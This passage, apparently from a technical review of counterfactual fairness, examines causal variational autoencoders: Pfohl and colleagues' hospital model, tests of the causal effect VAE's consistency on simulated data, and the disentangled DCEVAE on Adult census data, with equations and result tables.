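The training procedure follows the explanation, which is not equivalent to the equation when the record leaves U uncertain. Suppose a patient's record is equally consistent with a mild and a severe illness. In the patient's own group both illnesses lead to a long stay, but in the other group only the severe one does. A predictor that flags severe illness and ignores group membership treats the patient identically in both worlds, so it satisfies the explanation. But it flags half of the cases with a long stay in the actual world and all of those with a long stay in the counterfactual world, so it violates the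 equation.

### The causal graph and its source

In the assumed graph, U and A each influence both the medical record X and the outcome Y. U is independent of A. No arrow connects X to Y, so if a recent operation prolongs a stay, the model has to represent that effect through U.

*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) had used a similar graph with one more variable, a treatment that depends on U and A and affects Y. It built on the causal effect VAE, which estimates treatment effects when a confounder is hidden, but treated A as a second confounder instead of as another feature. Pfohl and colleagues adopted the idea of placing A upstream of all other recorded variables and inferring the remaining causes with a VAE.

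Madras and colleagues tested their model on records from a US trial that provided child care and home visits to premature infants with low birth weight. The sensitive attribute A was the mother's race, white or non-white, and birth weight was the hidden confounder. They simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew what would have happened to each child under either treatment and either race. The table shows the root mean squared error in the estimated effects, averaged over 500 runs.

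| Model | Effect of race on outcome | Effect of treatment on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.28 | 4.51 |
| Causal effect VAE, race as a feature | 3.04 | 3.80 |
| Madras and colleagues' better version | 2.78 | 3.81 |

Treating race as a confounder improved the estimated effect of race but not the estimated effect of the treatment. When the experimenters also hid head size and weeks of prematurity, the two features most correlated with birth weight, their model's error for race rose from 2.78 to 3.95. They also used each model to choose treatments. With their model, the share of children who got the better treatment differed by 3.0 percentage points between the two racial groups, compared with 4.2 points with the ordinary network.

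The simulation kept each child's features the same when it switched the mother's race. It therefore tested counterfactual outcomes and treatments, but not whether a VAE can generate the right counterfactual record.

Madras and colleagues prove that the effects are identifiable if the model recovers the full joint distribution, including the latents. This requires at least one recorded proxy for every confounder, which is hard to check. Pfohl and colleagues offer no such guarantee because they use a different graph and estimate different quantities.

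### The VAE and its two MMD terms

The VAE has an encoder that infers 128 latents from X and A, and separate decoders for X and Y. (One line of the appendix also gives the encoder Y, but a latent inferred from the outcome would probably have made the predictions far more accurate than they were.) Training minimises

$$
\begin{aligned}
-E_q[\lambda_x \log p(x \mid u, a) + \lambda_y \log p(y \mid u, a)]
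&+ \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u),\,p(u)\big)\\
&+ \lambda_2 \sum_{k} \mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u \mid A = a_k),\,p(u)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first part rewards reconstruction of the record and the outcome. The first MMD term compares the pooled latents of all patients with the prior, and the second compares each group's latents with the prior. The weights were 1,000 for the record, 10 for the outcome, 10,000 for the first MMD term and 1,000 for the second, chosen to keep the terms at a similar size.

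Pfohl and colleagues replaced the KL penalty in the ELBO with the first MMD term because the ordinary objective can produce latents that contain no information about the patient. But the KL penalty also discouraged the encoder from being overconfident about individuals, as in the earlier driver example. With the new objective, an encoder can be overconfident about every patient as long as the latents have the right distribution overall.

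The second MMD term is the independence penalty. If it reached zero, every group would match the prior, so the whole population would too, and the first term would be redundant. But this term is hard to estimate for small groups. Training used batches of 512 patients, of whom about 20 would be Black, and 20 samples are too few to estimate a 128-dimensional distribution well.

### The predictor's three-part loss

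Pfohl and colleagues first define the predictor h as a function of the record and A, but the version they trained takes U and A. No generated medical record ever reaches it. A counterfactual patient is the real patient's inferred latents with a different group label, plus an outcome that the VAE draws for that combination. The loss for one patient is

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(h(u,a),\,y) &+ \lambda_{\text{CF}} \sum_{a' \neq a} J(h(u,a'),\,y_{a'})\\
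&+ \lambda_{\text{CLP}} \sum_{a' \neq a} \mathbb{1}[y = y_{a'}]\,\big(\operatorname{logit} h(u,a') - \operatorname{logit} h(u,a)\big)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

J is the usual loss for predicted probabilities. The first part measures the error on the real outcome, and the second measures the error on the generated outcomes. The third part, the paired-prediction penalty, encourages similar predictions for the real patient and the counterfactual, but only when their outcomes match. It compares the predictions as logits, which are logarithms of odds. If the outcomes match, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% in one group and 30% in another adds 0.29 to the penalty.

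The penalty adapts counterfactual logit pairing, which *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) introduced for text. That method used absolute instead of squared differences and one randomly chosen counterfactual per example. It also let the designer leave out counterfactuals where equal predictions would be inappropriate, and the outcome condition has a similar purpose here.

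However, the outcome condition exempts almost nobody, because the predictor has to give its output before the outcome is known. Suppose being in another group would raise a patient's risk from 20% to 30%. The real and generated outcomes then match 62% of the time by chance (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), and each match pulls the two predictions together. The average penalty for this patient is zero only if both predictions are equal. The same is true of any patient whose outcomes have some chance of matching, so the condition makes a difference only for patients whose outcome would certainly change. For everyone else, a predictor with no penalty gives the same output for every group label, just as it would without the condition. Pfohl and colleagues wanted a criterion that allows accurate prediction when A affects Y, but in training theirs penalises an accurate predictor that is less than perfect.

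### Accuracy before and after the penalty

The baseline is an ordinary neural network that receives all the features and A, while the other models use the latents. The paired gap is the average of the third loss term before weighting, so it is not in percentage points. Converted roughly, a gap of 0.0237 for long stays means that changing a patient's group label moves a predicted risk of 20% by one to three percentage points. AUC-ROC is the same measure as AUROC in the previous section.

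| Penalty weight | Long stay: AUC-ROC | Long stay: paired gap | Death: AUC-ROC | Death: paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.851 | – | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.00111 | 0.820 | 0.00456 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.000111 | 0.800 | 0.000355 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.0000244 | 0.800 | 0.00000122 |

For long stays, AUC-ROC falls by 0.008 before the penalty has any weight. Increasing the penalty then shrinks the gap almost a thousandfold with no further measurable drop in AUC-ROC. For deaths, AUC-ROC falls by 0.034 before the penalty has any weight and by another 0.059 as the penalty grows.

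The loss before the penalty has at least two possible causes. The latent models take one random draw of 128 numbers as input instead of the full record. The models selected with the penalty at zero also gave the generated outcomes a weight of 10, and each patient had five counterfactual groups, so the generated outcomes outweighed the real one by 50 to 1. The published results don't separate these causes.

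The models that predict death also got worse on other measures before the penalty was applied. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients actually die, fell from 0.267 to 0.193 and then hardly changed. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose from 0.0206 to 0.0254. A model that gave everyone a 2.3% risk of death would score about 0.0225. Four of the five latent models did worse than that, and the fifth did about the same.

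Ignoring race probably doesn't require the further loss of 0.059. Among white patients alone, AUC-ROC fell from 0.840 without the penalty to 0.768 at the highest weight. These patients all have the same group label, so the label can't help rank them. A more likely explanation is how Pfohl and colleagues chose their models. At each penalty weight, they kept the model with the smallest paired gap on validation data, regardless of accuracy, and making all predictions more alike can shrink that gap. The other training settings also varied from row to row. With gender as A, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the gap for deaths from 0.0363 to 0.0000034, while AUC-ROC fell only from 0.879 to 0.872. At a weight of 10, AUC-ROC dropped to 0.760.

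Comparisons within smaller groups are less informative. For Black patients, the AUC-ROC for predicting death was 0.878 without the penalty and 0.890 at the highest penalty weight, but the test set probably included only about ten deaths in this group.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) later tested penalties for group criteria, including equalized odds, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, with some data from the same Stanford repository. The models used patients' recorded features directly, without a VAE, and the penalties still reduced performance within groups in almost every case. Pfohl and colleagues encourage researchers to "step outside the algorithmic fairness frame" and examine the causes of health disparities and the setting in which a hospital would use the model.

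### The direction of the differences for Black patients

Among pairs with matching outcomes, switching Black patients to any other group without the penalty lowered the average predicted probability of a long stay, and switching other patients to Black raised it. Modest penalty weights greatly reduced both differences. Pfohl and colleagues interpret the direction and size of these differences as a measure of the bias that standard training may produce.

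That reading is doubtful, because the model without the penalty was not trained in a standard way. Generated outcomes outweighed real ones by 50 to 1, so it mostly learned the effect that the VAE's outcome decoder attributes to race. Even if the decoder is right that Black patients have longer stays than otherwise similar patients, a difference in predictions among matched pairs would not show that the predictor is biased. If a patient's true risk is 30% in one world and 20% in the other, an accurate predictor's estimates will differ by 10 points whether or not the outcomes match.

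The model's death predictions followed a similar pattern for patients whose race was recorded as "Unknown", 7.2% of whom died. It is unclear what the counterfactual means for this group, since "Unknown" describes the hospital's records. Some patients may have no race recorded because they were too ill to give it.

### A gap measured inside the VAE

Pfohl and colleagues say that a predictor that passes their test may still be unfair under the process that produced the data. Every counterfactual in the test comes from their VAE, and a VAE can reproduce the observed data and still generate the wrong counterfactuals. They planned to study the problem with simulations and sensitivity analyses, which vary the untestable assumptions to see how much the conclusions change.

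The test is also the weaker of the two described for the law school data, because it keeps the inferred latents fixed and changes only the group label. A predictor that ignores the label therefore has a gap of zero, even if the latents reveal race. The stronger test would detect this leakage, but it would still depend on how the VAE models the effect of race on the record.

The causal graph is open to question. Pfohl and colleagues (2025) no longer treat A as a direct cause of X or Y. They attribute differences between groups to unobserved factors that are distributed differently across the groups. Nothing in such a graph is a descendant of A, so any predictor that uses only the medical record is counterfactually fair by the non-descendant lemma. An ordinary network trained on the Stanford records without the race column would therefore be counterfactually fair, with no VAE or penalty.

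## Tests of a causal autoencoder on data with known answers

Nobody can check the counterfactual patients in the hospital study, because no patient has a second record with a different race. Simulated data can be checked because the correct answer is known from the equations that generated it. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) used such data to test the causal effect VAE, which Madras and colleagues had extended and the hospital study had adapted.

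### A hidden confounder and its stand-ins

Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, introduced the causal effect VAE (CEVAE) to estimate how a treatment T changes an outcome Y when a confounder U is hidden. In their example, U is socio-economic status, which affects both the medicines patients can get and their general health. Nobody records it directly, but income and place of residence, written X, are noisy indicators of it. The papers call these indicators proxies, but they are proxies for U, not for A. The graph has arrows from U to X, T and Y, and from T to Y.

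If U were recorded, a modeller could find the outcome distribution at each value of U and average over the population:

$$p(y \mid do(t)) = \int p(y \mid u, t)\,p(u)\,du,$$

where do(t) means intervening to give everyone treatment t. Using X in place of U gives the wrong answer. In an example based on the paper's appendix, U is a fair coin flip, T equals U 80% of the time, X equals U 90% of the time, and Y = 1 whenever T and U differ. If everyone were treated, 50% would have Y = 1. Among the people who actually get the treatment, the figure is 20%. Adjusting for X raises it to 36%, so a stand-in that is right 90% of the time removes only about half of the bias.

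CEVAE tries to infer U instead. Its encoder takes X, T and Y, and its decoders reconstruct X and T from U, and Y from U and T. The ELBO for one record is

$$E_q[\log p(x \mid u) + \log p(t \mid u) + \log p(y \mid u, t)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid x, t, y)\,\|\,p(u)).$$

After training, the modeller puts the prior and the decoder for Y into the adjustment formula.

### The theorem and its condition

Louizos and colleagues use the adjustment formula to prove that if the model recovers the joint distribution p(u, x, t, y), it gives the right treatment effect, both on average and for people with given features. The data contain only X, T and Y, so recovering the joint distribution is the difficult part, and the theorem assumes it. Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, object that the theorem amounts to an example in which the formula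 works. Louizos and colleagues do state the assumption. They list cases in which recovery is possible, such as when there are three independent stand-ins for U, and acknowledge that little theory shows when a VAE finds the true model.

Without stand-ins for U, the effect of T on Y cannot be recovered. Suppose T and Y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Two models fit these data perfectly. In one, T raises Y by 0.5 per unit and U has no effect. In the other, T has no effect on Y, and U raises both by 0.71 per unit.

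Two stand-ins can settle the matter if the equations are linear and the noise is normal. The following model uses coefficients from one of Rissanen and Marttinen's experiments:

$$X_1 = U + e_1, \quad X_2 = U + e_2, \quad T = 0.5U + e_T, \quad Y = T + 0.6U + e_Y.$$

The noise has standard deviation 2 in the stand-ins and 1 in T and Y. The true effect of T is 1. With the average of X₁ and X₂ as the control, a regression of Y on T gives

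$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{1.55v - 0.55}{1.25v - 0.25},$$

where v is the variance of that average. Here v = 3, of which 2 is noise, and the estimate is 1.17. Leaving out the stand-ins altogether gives 1.24, so controlling for them helps only a little. But the covariance between X₁ and X₂ is 1, because they share U and nothing else. Putting v = 1 into the formula gives exactly 1. This correction comes from earlier work by Kuroki and Pearl, and it fails if the stand-ins share anything besides U.

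Rissanen and Marttinen note that no VAE can strictly recover the whole joint distribution, since other latents fit equally well. For example, replacing U with −U throughout changes neither the fit nor the treatment effect. They therefore ask only whether the estimate of p(y | do(t)) is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the truth as the sample grows. They test CEVAE for this with unknown equation forms, an unknown distribution of U, and complicated stand-ins for U.

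### Linear-Gaussian data

CEVAE passes the easiest test, which uses linear decoders and one latent variable. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that this version gives the correct effect if it has unlimited data and training reaches the highest possible ELBO. This version can represent the true process and its encoder can match the exact posterior, so maximising the ELBO reproduces the true joint distribution of X, T and Y, whose covariances determine the effect.

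The full version, with neural networks and ten latents, also converged towards the truth on all five sets of randomly chosen coefficients, though it was usually less accurate at a given sample size.

The extra latents could have led the model to a wrong effect estimate. A linear version with two latents did this when started from hand-picked values, and its loss was indistinguishable from that of a correct model. It used one latent mainly for the stand-ins and the other partly for T and Y, so it misestimated how much of the relation between T and Y came from U. The full version avoided this through *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder leaves some latents at the prior, where they carry no information. It used only one of its ten latents. When Rissanen and Marttinen discouraged collapse in a linear version with ten latents, twenty training runs gave scattered, wrong estimates, again with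 no visible increase in the loss.

Using one latent does not always work. In another test, a third stand-in contained only noise, with a standard deviation of 20, and a rotation mixed it into the other two. A single latent modelled the noise because that improved reconstruction most. With two latents, the model could use one for the noise and the other for U, and it estimated the effect correctly.

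### A binary confounder and a Gaussian latent

In the next test, U, T, Y and both stand-ins were binary. An analytical method designed for such data gave estimates that approached the true values as the sample grew. CEVAE, which assumes a Gaussian latent, gave reasonable estimates but converged to the wrong values. Results were similar for four more binary processes, with one possible exception in which confounding hardly mattered. In that process, the true rate of Y = 1 without treatment was 46.8%, and the rate among people who were actually untreated was 47.3%.

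Counting parameters suggests why misspecifying the latent variable matters. The joint distribution of four binary variables has 15 free probabilities. A model with a binary U has 11 parameters, but one with a three-valued U has 17, more than the data can determine. A Gaussian latent with flexible decoders can imitate three groups or thirty. The prior and the training procedure then help determine which model CEVAE learns.

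A version of CEVAE with a binary latent variable did very well on the first binary process, but it seemed to get stuck in poor solutions on some others. Choosing the right latent variable also requires some knowledge of the confounder, and CEVAE was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Louizos and colleagues had drawn a more encouraging conclusion from a similar test. They gave CEVAE five continuous latents to model a binary confounder and found that it needed more data than a version with a binary latent, but still had much smaller errors than methods that adjusted directly for X. The two findings are compatible, because CEVAE can have smaller errors than those methods without converging to the correct answer.

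### Duplicated stand-ins

The most instructive failure occurs when a copy of each stand-in is added to the linear-Gaussian data. The copies contain no new information, and the true effect is still identifiable. But Rissanen and Marttinen prove that the ELBO of a CEVAE with two latents can then increase without limit while the model's estimate of the effect converges to the one obtained by adjusting directly for X.

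A simplified version of their argument uses one latent and one stand-in. Let the encoder store the value of X₁ in the latent with standard deviation s, and let the decoder reconstruct X₁ with the same standard deviation. Reducing s has two effects on the ELBO:

- The KL penalty grows by about 2.3 each time s falls by a factor of ten, because the encoder's distribution becomes narrower than the prior.
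- The reconstruction term also grows by 2.3, because the decoder assigns a higher density to the recorded value.

With one copy of X₁, the reconstruction gain and the KL penalty cancel, so extreme precision doesn't improve the objective. With two copies, the same latent reconstructs both, and each tenfold increase in precision improves reconstruction by 4.6 while raising the penalty by only 2.3. The terms for T and Y are too limited to offset this gain. The latents therefore encode X₁ and X₂ precisely, including their noise, and the decoder for Y learns p(y | x, t) instead of p(y | u, t). In the numerical example, this gives an estimated effect of 1.17 instead of 1.

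Exact copies are artificial, so Rissanen and Marttinen also tried copies with slight noise added. The estimate still matched direct adjustment, and more data did not help. They expect the same problem whenever stand-ins are correlated for reasons other than U, as the pixels of an image or the answers to two similar survey questions would be.

### Reweighting the reconstruction term

If duplication counts the stand-ins twice, multiplying their reconstruction term, log p(x | u), by one half should correct the error. With that weight, the estimate on the duplicated data jumped to the true value. With weights near one, the model still adjusted for the stand-ins, and with weights below one half, the estimate became wrong again. Near zero, the latent no longer had to represent X, and the estimate was the same as with no adjustment.

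Rissanen and Marttinen tried the repair on two more realistic datasets. In the first, the stand-ins were images of handwritten digits and one simple numerical variable. A generator with three latents produced the images, and one of those latents served as the confounder. The second dataset came from the US infant health trial that Madras and colleagues also used. One recorded feature served as the hidden confounder, and the others were its stand-ins. Since the trial had only 747 children, Rissanen and Marttinen trained a separate VAE to generate more data. They then simulated the outcomes with a treatment effect of 1.

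| Stand-ins | Weight of 1 | Best result with a lower weight |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated measurements | Same as adjusting for X | Correct at 0.5 |
| Digit images | Estimates still unstable after 500 passes through the data | Almost exactly correct at 0.05 |
| Infant health features | Same as adjusting for X | Sometimes close, but no weight was consistently correct |

For the images, weights of 0.1 and 0.01 gave stable but slightly inaccurate estimates. The infant health result is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether the effect can be identified from those features.

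The experimenters could recognise 0.5 and 0.05 as good weights only because they knew the true effects, which a user with real data wouldn't know. The right weight depends on how much of the correlation among the stand-ins comes from something other than U, and U is hidden. ELBOs can't be meaningfully compared across weights because each weight defines a different objective. Testing how well the model predicts Y from X and T on held-out records doesn't help either, because a correct causal model and one that adjusts directly for X can predict equally well yet give different estimates of the treatment effect.

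Even with the weight fixed, a lower loss does not always mean a better estimate. The 2017 paper introduced a benchmark of 11,984 pairs of low-weight twins, in which the "treatment" is being the heavier twin and the outcome is death within a year. The true death rates are 16.4% for heavier twins and 18.9% for lighter ones. The confounder is the length of the pregnancy, in ten categories, and the stand-ins are three copies of it with independent random errors. Three independent stand-ins are enough for recovery in theory, so the conditions should be favourable. But when Rissanen and Marttinen trained CEVAE ten times on the same sample, the runs gave different estimates, whether the sample had 10,000 or 50,000 records. Their final losses were nearly equal, and some runs with slightly lower losses had worse estimates.

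The original results on the twins were better, but one is suspicious. Louizos and colleagues found that CEVAE's error in the average effect stayed low even when the copies were pure noise. Such copies could not have helped CEVAE recover the confounder. Other features, such as known risk factors for early birth, may have contained some information about it, or the estimate may have been good for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

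### How much carries over to fairness

Rissanen and Marttinen list the hospital study's model among models related to CEVAE whose consistency is largely unknown. They caution that they tested only CEVAE, that their study is mainly empirical, and that they cannot guarantee similar results on other data. They describe the failures as counterexamples and say they don't want to discourage research on such models.

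Fairness models also usually have a different causal graph, with A at the root and U independent of it, so nothing confounds A. The average effect of A on the outcome is then the difference between the groups' average outcomes. A VAE that fits each group's data estimates this difference correctly whatever its latents represent. The errors in the tests therefore don't carry over directly to fairness models, unless something confounds A or the model also contains a confounded treatment, as Madras and colleagues' does.

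However, counterfactual fairness needs the right counterfactual for each person, which is harder to get than the right average. Rissanen and Marttinen left individual effects out of their analysis to keep it simple. A model could pass all their tests and still generate the wrong individual counterfactuals, since different sets of individual counterfactuals can have the same averages.

The duplication problem can arise without confounding, because it comes from the ELBO. Take the earlier model X = (1 + A)U + e, and suppose the data contain X twice. The VAE can then raise its ELBO by storing U and the noise together in one very precise latent. If that latent has the same distribution in both groups and X always increases with it, switching A moves people to the same rank in the other group. A person with A = 1 and X = 2 gets a counterfactual X of 1.26, whereas the correct counterfactual averages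 1.2 if the noise stays fixed and 0.8 if it is redrawn. With an additive equation, such as X = 2A + U + e, storing U and the noise together gives the right counterfactual under fixed noise, so duplication is not always harmful.

Hospital records probably contain many near-duplicates, since a diagnosis often appears alongside the test that confirmed it and the drug that treats it. Pfohl and colleagues chose reconstruction weights to balance their objective, which may make training more stable but is no reason to expect correct counterfactuals.

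### Repairs and later tests

*Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder with Uniform Treatment* (Im, Cho and Razavian, 2021) proposed reweighting people instead of the reconstruction term. CEVAE learns from data in which some people were much likelier than others to be treated, but it has to predict everyone's outcomes with and without treatment. To correct for this, the method gives each person a weight of 1/(2p(t | x)), so someone with a 10% chance of the treatment they got counts five times. This reduced errors on simulated and infant health data. But the weights balance only X between the treatment groups, not U, and the method still assumes that the model can recover the joint distribution.

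Wu and Fukumizu cite Rissanen and Marttinen's results as evidence that CEVAE often fails. Their own VAE learns a *prognostic score*, a summary that contains everything about a person that matters for the outcome, instead of trying to recover the confounder. In simulations with 100 random processes per setting, it estimated individual-level effects more accurately than CEVAE in every setting. It also did well on data simulated from a social network, although its estimates of the average effect were between 1.68 and 2.08 and the true value was 1. They prove that their method identifies the effect when there is no hidden confounding, and leave the case with hidden confounding to future work.

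Other repairs use VAEs with identifiability guarantees. In *Causal Effect Estimation using identifiable Variational AutoEncoder with Latent Confounders*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) address stand-ins that also reflect consequences of the treatment, so that adjusting for them in the ordinary way would bias the estimate. In *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025), the inferred latents matched two simulated confounders with scores of about 0.80 out of 1, after allowing for reordering and rescaling. CEVAE's error in the same paper ranged from about 0.1 in the easiest setting to about 20 in the hardest. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* still calls identifiability a central challenge for such models and links it to posterior collapse, which kept CEVAE from failing on linear-Gaussian data.

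Stronger guarantees require the modeller to know more. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) shows that one proxy for the confounder can be enough, but the modeller must know exactly how it mismeasures the confounder. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (2025) requires two sets of proxies, one related to the treatment and one to the outcome, and bounds the average error when one of its main assumptions fails. *CausalProfiler* (2025) tested estimators on simulated data with 60% of the variables hidden. One of them, DeCaFlow, performed reliably, with a mean error of 0.34, but it requires the full causal graph, including the hidden variables.

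Suk and Li (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates*, use the grouping in data such as pupils within schools. They first predict treatment and outcome from the recorded features, then use a VAE to infer what members of the same cluster still have in common. Duplicated features should matter less because the latent variable only has to explain what the features don't. The method cannot find a confounder that varies between individuals within a cluster.

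*VIGOR+* (2025) still uses CEVAE's latent as a reference for judging possible confounders that a language model proposes. If the latent has only stored the proxies, as it did with the duplicated data, a proposed confounder could score well by resembling those proxies.

The repair most relevant to fairness adds checks on individual counterfactuals during training. In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) point out that CEVAE and similar models, including one designed for counterfactual fairness, are trained without such checks, so a decoder can ignore the treatment. Their method adds two terms to the objective. The first rewards generated outcomes that look like those of similar people who really had the other treatment. The second feeds the generated outcome back into the encoder and penalises any change in the inferred latent.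 With A in place of the treatment, the second term would penalise the shift from 0.5 to 0.8 in the earlier law school discussion. The method assumes no hidden confounding, which is easier to accept for an A at the root of the graph than for a medical treatment. But the first term checks only whether a counterfactual is plausible for someone in the other group, and the second depends on the model's own encoder to test whether it still describes the same person.

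## Splitting the latent variable on census records and face images

The causal effect VAE and the hospital model both use a single latent variable for all the unrecorded causes of a person's features. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021) argue that one latent is not enough, because A affects some features and is only correlated with others. Their disentangled causal effect VAE (DCEVAE) gives each set of features its own latent.

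### Two ways for a single latent to fail

The paper's example is a woman who attended a women-only school. If she had been a man, she would have gone to a different school, but her birth year would have been the same. A counterfactual record should therefore change the school and keep the birth year, even if the men and women in the data differ in average age. Gender need not cause that age difference. For example, a company's female employees may be younger because it began hiring women late.

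In the causal effect VAE, the feature decoder receives U but not A. If gender influenced the choice of school, U has to contain that influence, which remains when the modeller switches A. A woman who attended a women-only school therefore becomes a counterfactual man who attended the same school. Louizos and colleagues designed the model for medical treatments, which come after the recorded features and so cannot affect them.

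The hospital model does pass A to the decoder, and its independence penalty pushes A's influence out of U. The penalty makes the groups' latents match, regardless of why the groups differ. If the women are younger on average, U cannot contain that difference, so the decoder has to produce it from A, and switching A changes the person's birth year.

Suppose the women in a dataset (A = 1) were born in 1980 on average and the men (A = 0) in 1970, with the same spread. A test score equals 2A + V, where V is an unrecorded factor unrelated to gender and birth year. One woman was born in 1982 and scored 5.

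| | Birth year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her record | 1982 | 5 |
| Correct counterfactual | 1982 | 3 |
| One latent, features decoded without A | 1982 | 5 |
| One latent, successful independence penalty | 1972 | 3 |

In the last row, a woman born two years after the average for women becomes a man born two years after the average for men. (This assumes that the decoder keeps people's rank within their group.)

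The penalty can also reduce accuracy. Birth year is not a descendant of gender, so by the non-descendant lemma a counterfactually fair predictor may use all of it, including the ten-year difference between the groups. But a latent variable that satisfies the penalty no longer contains that difference.

### The two latents and the discriminator

To use DCEVAE, the modeller divides the features by hand into X_d, which A affects, and X_r, which it does not. The model then assumes that

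- A and a latent U_d produce X_d,
- another latent, U_r, produces X_r without A, and
- A, U_d and U_r together produce Y.

Switching A cannot change the birth year, because the decoder for X_r never receives A. One encoder infers U_d from A, X_d and Y, and another infers U_r from A, X_r and Y. The ELBO is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&E_q[\log p(y \mid a, u_d, u_r) + \log p(x_d \mid a, u_d) + \log p(x_r \mid u_r)]\\
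&\quad - \mathrm{KL}(q(u_d \mid a, x_d, y)\,\|\,p(u_d)) - \mathrm{KL}(q(u_r \mid a, x_r, y)\,\|\,p(u_r)).
\end{aligned}
$$

(The paper prints plus signs before the KL terms, presumably by mistake.)

U_r may be correlated with A, but U_d has to be independent of A and U_r taken together. Otherwise it could store A's influence on X_d, as the latent in the causal effect VAE does. To enforce this independence, Kim and colleagues train a *discriminator*, a network that receives values of A, U_d and U_r and estimates the probability D that all three belong to the same person. In half of its training examples, the value of U_d comes from another person. If U_d is independent of the other two, the examples with and without the swap have the same distribution, so the best estimate is always 50%.

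The autoencoder's training penalty is the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over the genuine examples. An example with D = 0.8 adds 1.39, and one with D = 0.5 adds nothing. With the best possible discriminator, this average equals the KL divergence between the real joint distribution of A, U_d and U_r and a distribution in which U_d is independent of A and U_r.

The discriminator is a jointly trained adversary, so Elazar and Goldberg's warning against relying on adversarial training applies. However, Kim and colleagues prove that in a linear version, a very heavy penalty makes U_d and U_r uncorrelated, though this does not show that either latent matches a real cause.

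### From fair latents to a classifier

For fair prediction, Kim and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the decoder's predicted outcomes under the two values of A:

$$\beta_f\,E_q\big[\,\|p(y \mid a, u_d, u_r) - p(y \mid a', u_d, u_r)\|_2\,\big].$$

The decoder then generates features and outcomes under both values of A, and these become the training data for an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression. At test time, the classifier receives the real, unmodified A and X.

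This last step can bring the unfairness back, because the classifier isn't given the latents and has to reconstruct them from A and X. If X_d = 2A + V, a linear predictor can recover V by computing X_d − 2A. But suppose instead that X_d = (1 + A)V, where V averages 0 and has the same spread in both groups, and the groups are equal in size. The best linear predictor of V is then 0.6X_d. For a person with V = 1, it predicts 0.6 if A = 0 and 1.2 if A = 1, even though the outcomes in the training data were perfectly fair.

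### Effects of sex in the Adult data

In the Adult experiment, A was sex and Y was high income. Kim and colleagues put race, age and native country in X_r and everything else in X_d. Before adding the fairness term, they tested how well each model estimated the effect of sex on income. The total effect is the difference between the share of people who would have a high income if everyone were male and the share if everyone were female. The conditional effects are the same difference within four groups defined by race and native country.

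| Model | Total effect | Error in conditional effects |
|---|---|---|
| "Real data" benchmark | 0.194 | – |
| Causal effect VAE | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Hospital model | 0.148 | 0.179 |
| DCEVAE | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| CausalGAN, complete graph | 0.196 | 0.137 |
| CausalGAN, DCEVAE's simpler graph | 0.243 | 0.269 |

CausalGAN is a generative adversarial network whose parts follow a given causal graph. The printed formula for the conditional error averages over the four groups, but the reported values fit a sum. DCEVAE's average error per group is therefore about 0.023, compared with 0.085 for the causal effect VAE and 0.045 for the hospital model.

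The causal effect VAE's result fits Kim and colleagues' argument. If U contains the influence of sex on occupation and working hours, switching A captures only the direct effect on income, so the estimate is too small.

The hospital model's low estimate is harder to explain with their argument. If the independence penalty works, the estimated total effect is the gap between the income rates that the decoder reproduces for men and women. Losing the correlation with age should not shrink that gap. Unless the benchmark differs from the raw gap, either the penalty did not fully work or the decoder reproduced incomes poorly.

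DCEVAE's estimates for the four groups also varied too little, ranging from 0.157 to 0.188, while the benchmark ranges from 0.127 to 0.202. Using the overall figure of 0.194 for every group would have given an error of 0.155, worse than DCEVAE's but better than either single-latent model's.

### Where the benchmark comes from

The five "real data" effects are the same as those in Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, which introduced CFGAN, a generator of fair data. Xu and colleagues reduced every attribute in Adult to two values, estimated a causal graph from the data, and calculated the effects of sex under that graph, assuming that the effects were identifiable. The benchmark is therefore another model's estimate, and it could be wrong if the graph is wrong.

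The benchmark also contains only averages, so it does not test individual counterfactuals. An effect of 0.2 in a group could mean that everyone's chance of a high income rises by 20 percentage points, or that one person in five goes from certainly having a low income to certainly having a high one.

The 2019 paper also shows why a modeller would want U_d. Four types of classifier that used only features unaffected by sex were each 76.15% accurate, compared with about 82% for classifiers trained on the original data. The identical scores suggest that all four gave everyone the same prediction. A support vector machine trained on the causal effect VAE's data also scored 76.15% in every run, so it probably did the same.

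Kim and colleagues report that DCEVAE with the fairness term was about as accurate as CFGAN and left similarly small effects of sex, although CFGAN had the complete causal graph. When CFGAN had only the simpler graph, it was less accurate and the effects were larger. These effects were measured in the generated data, so they do not show how the final classifier would treat a real person and that person's counterfactual.

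### Adding a mustache to a photograph

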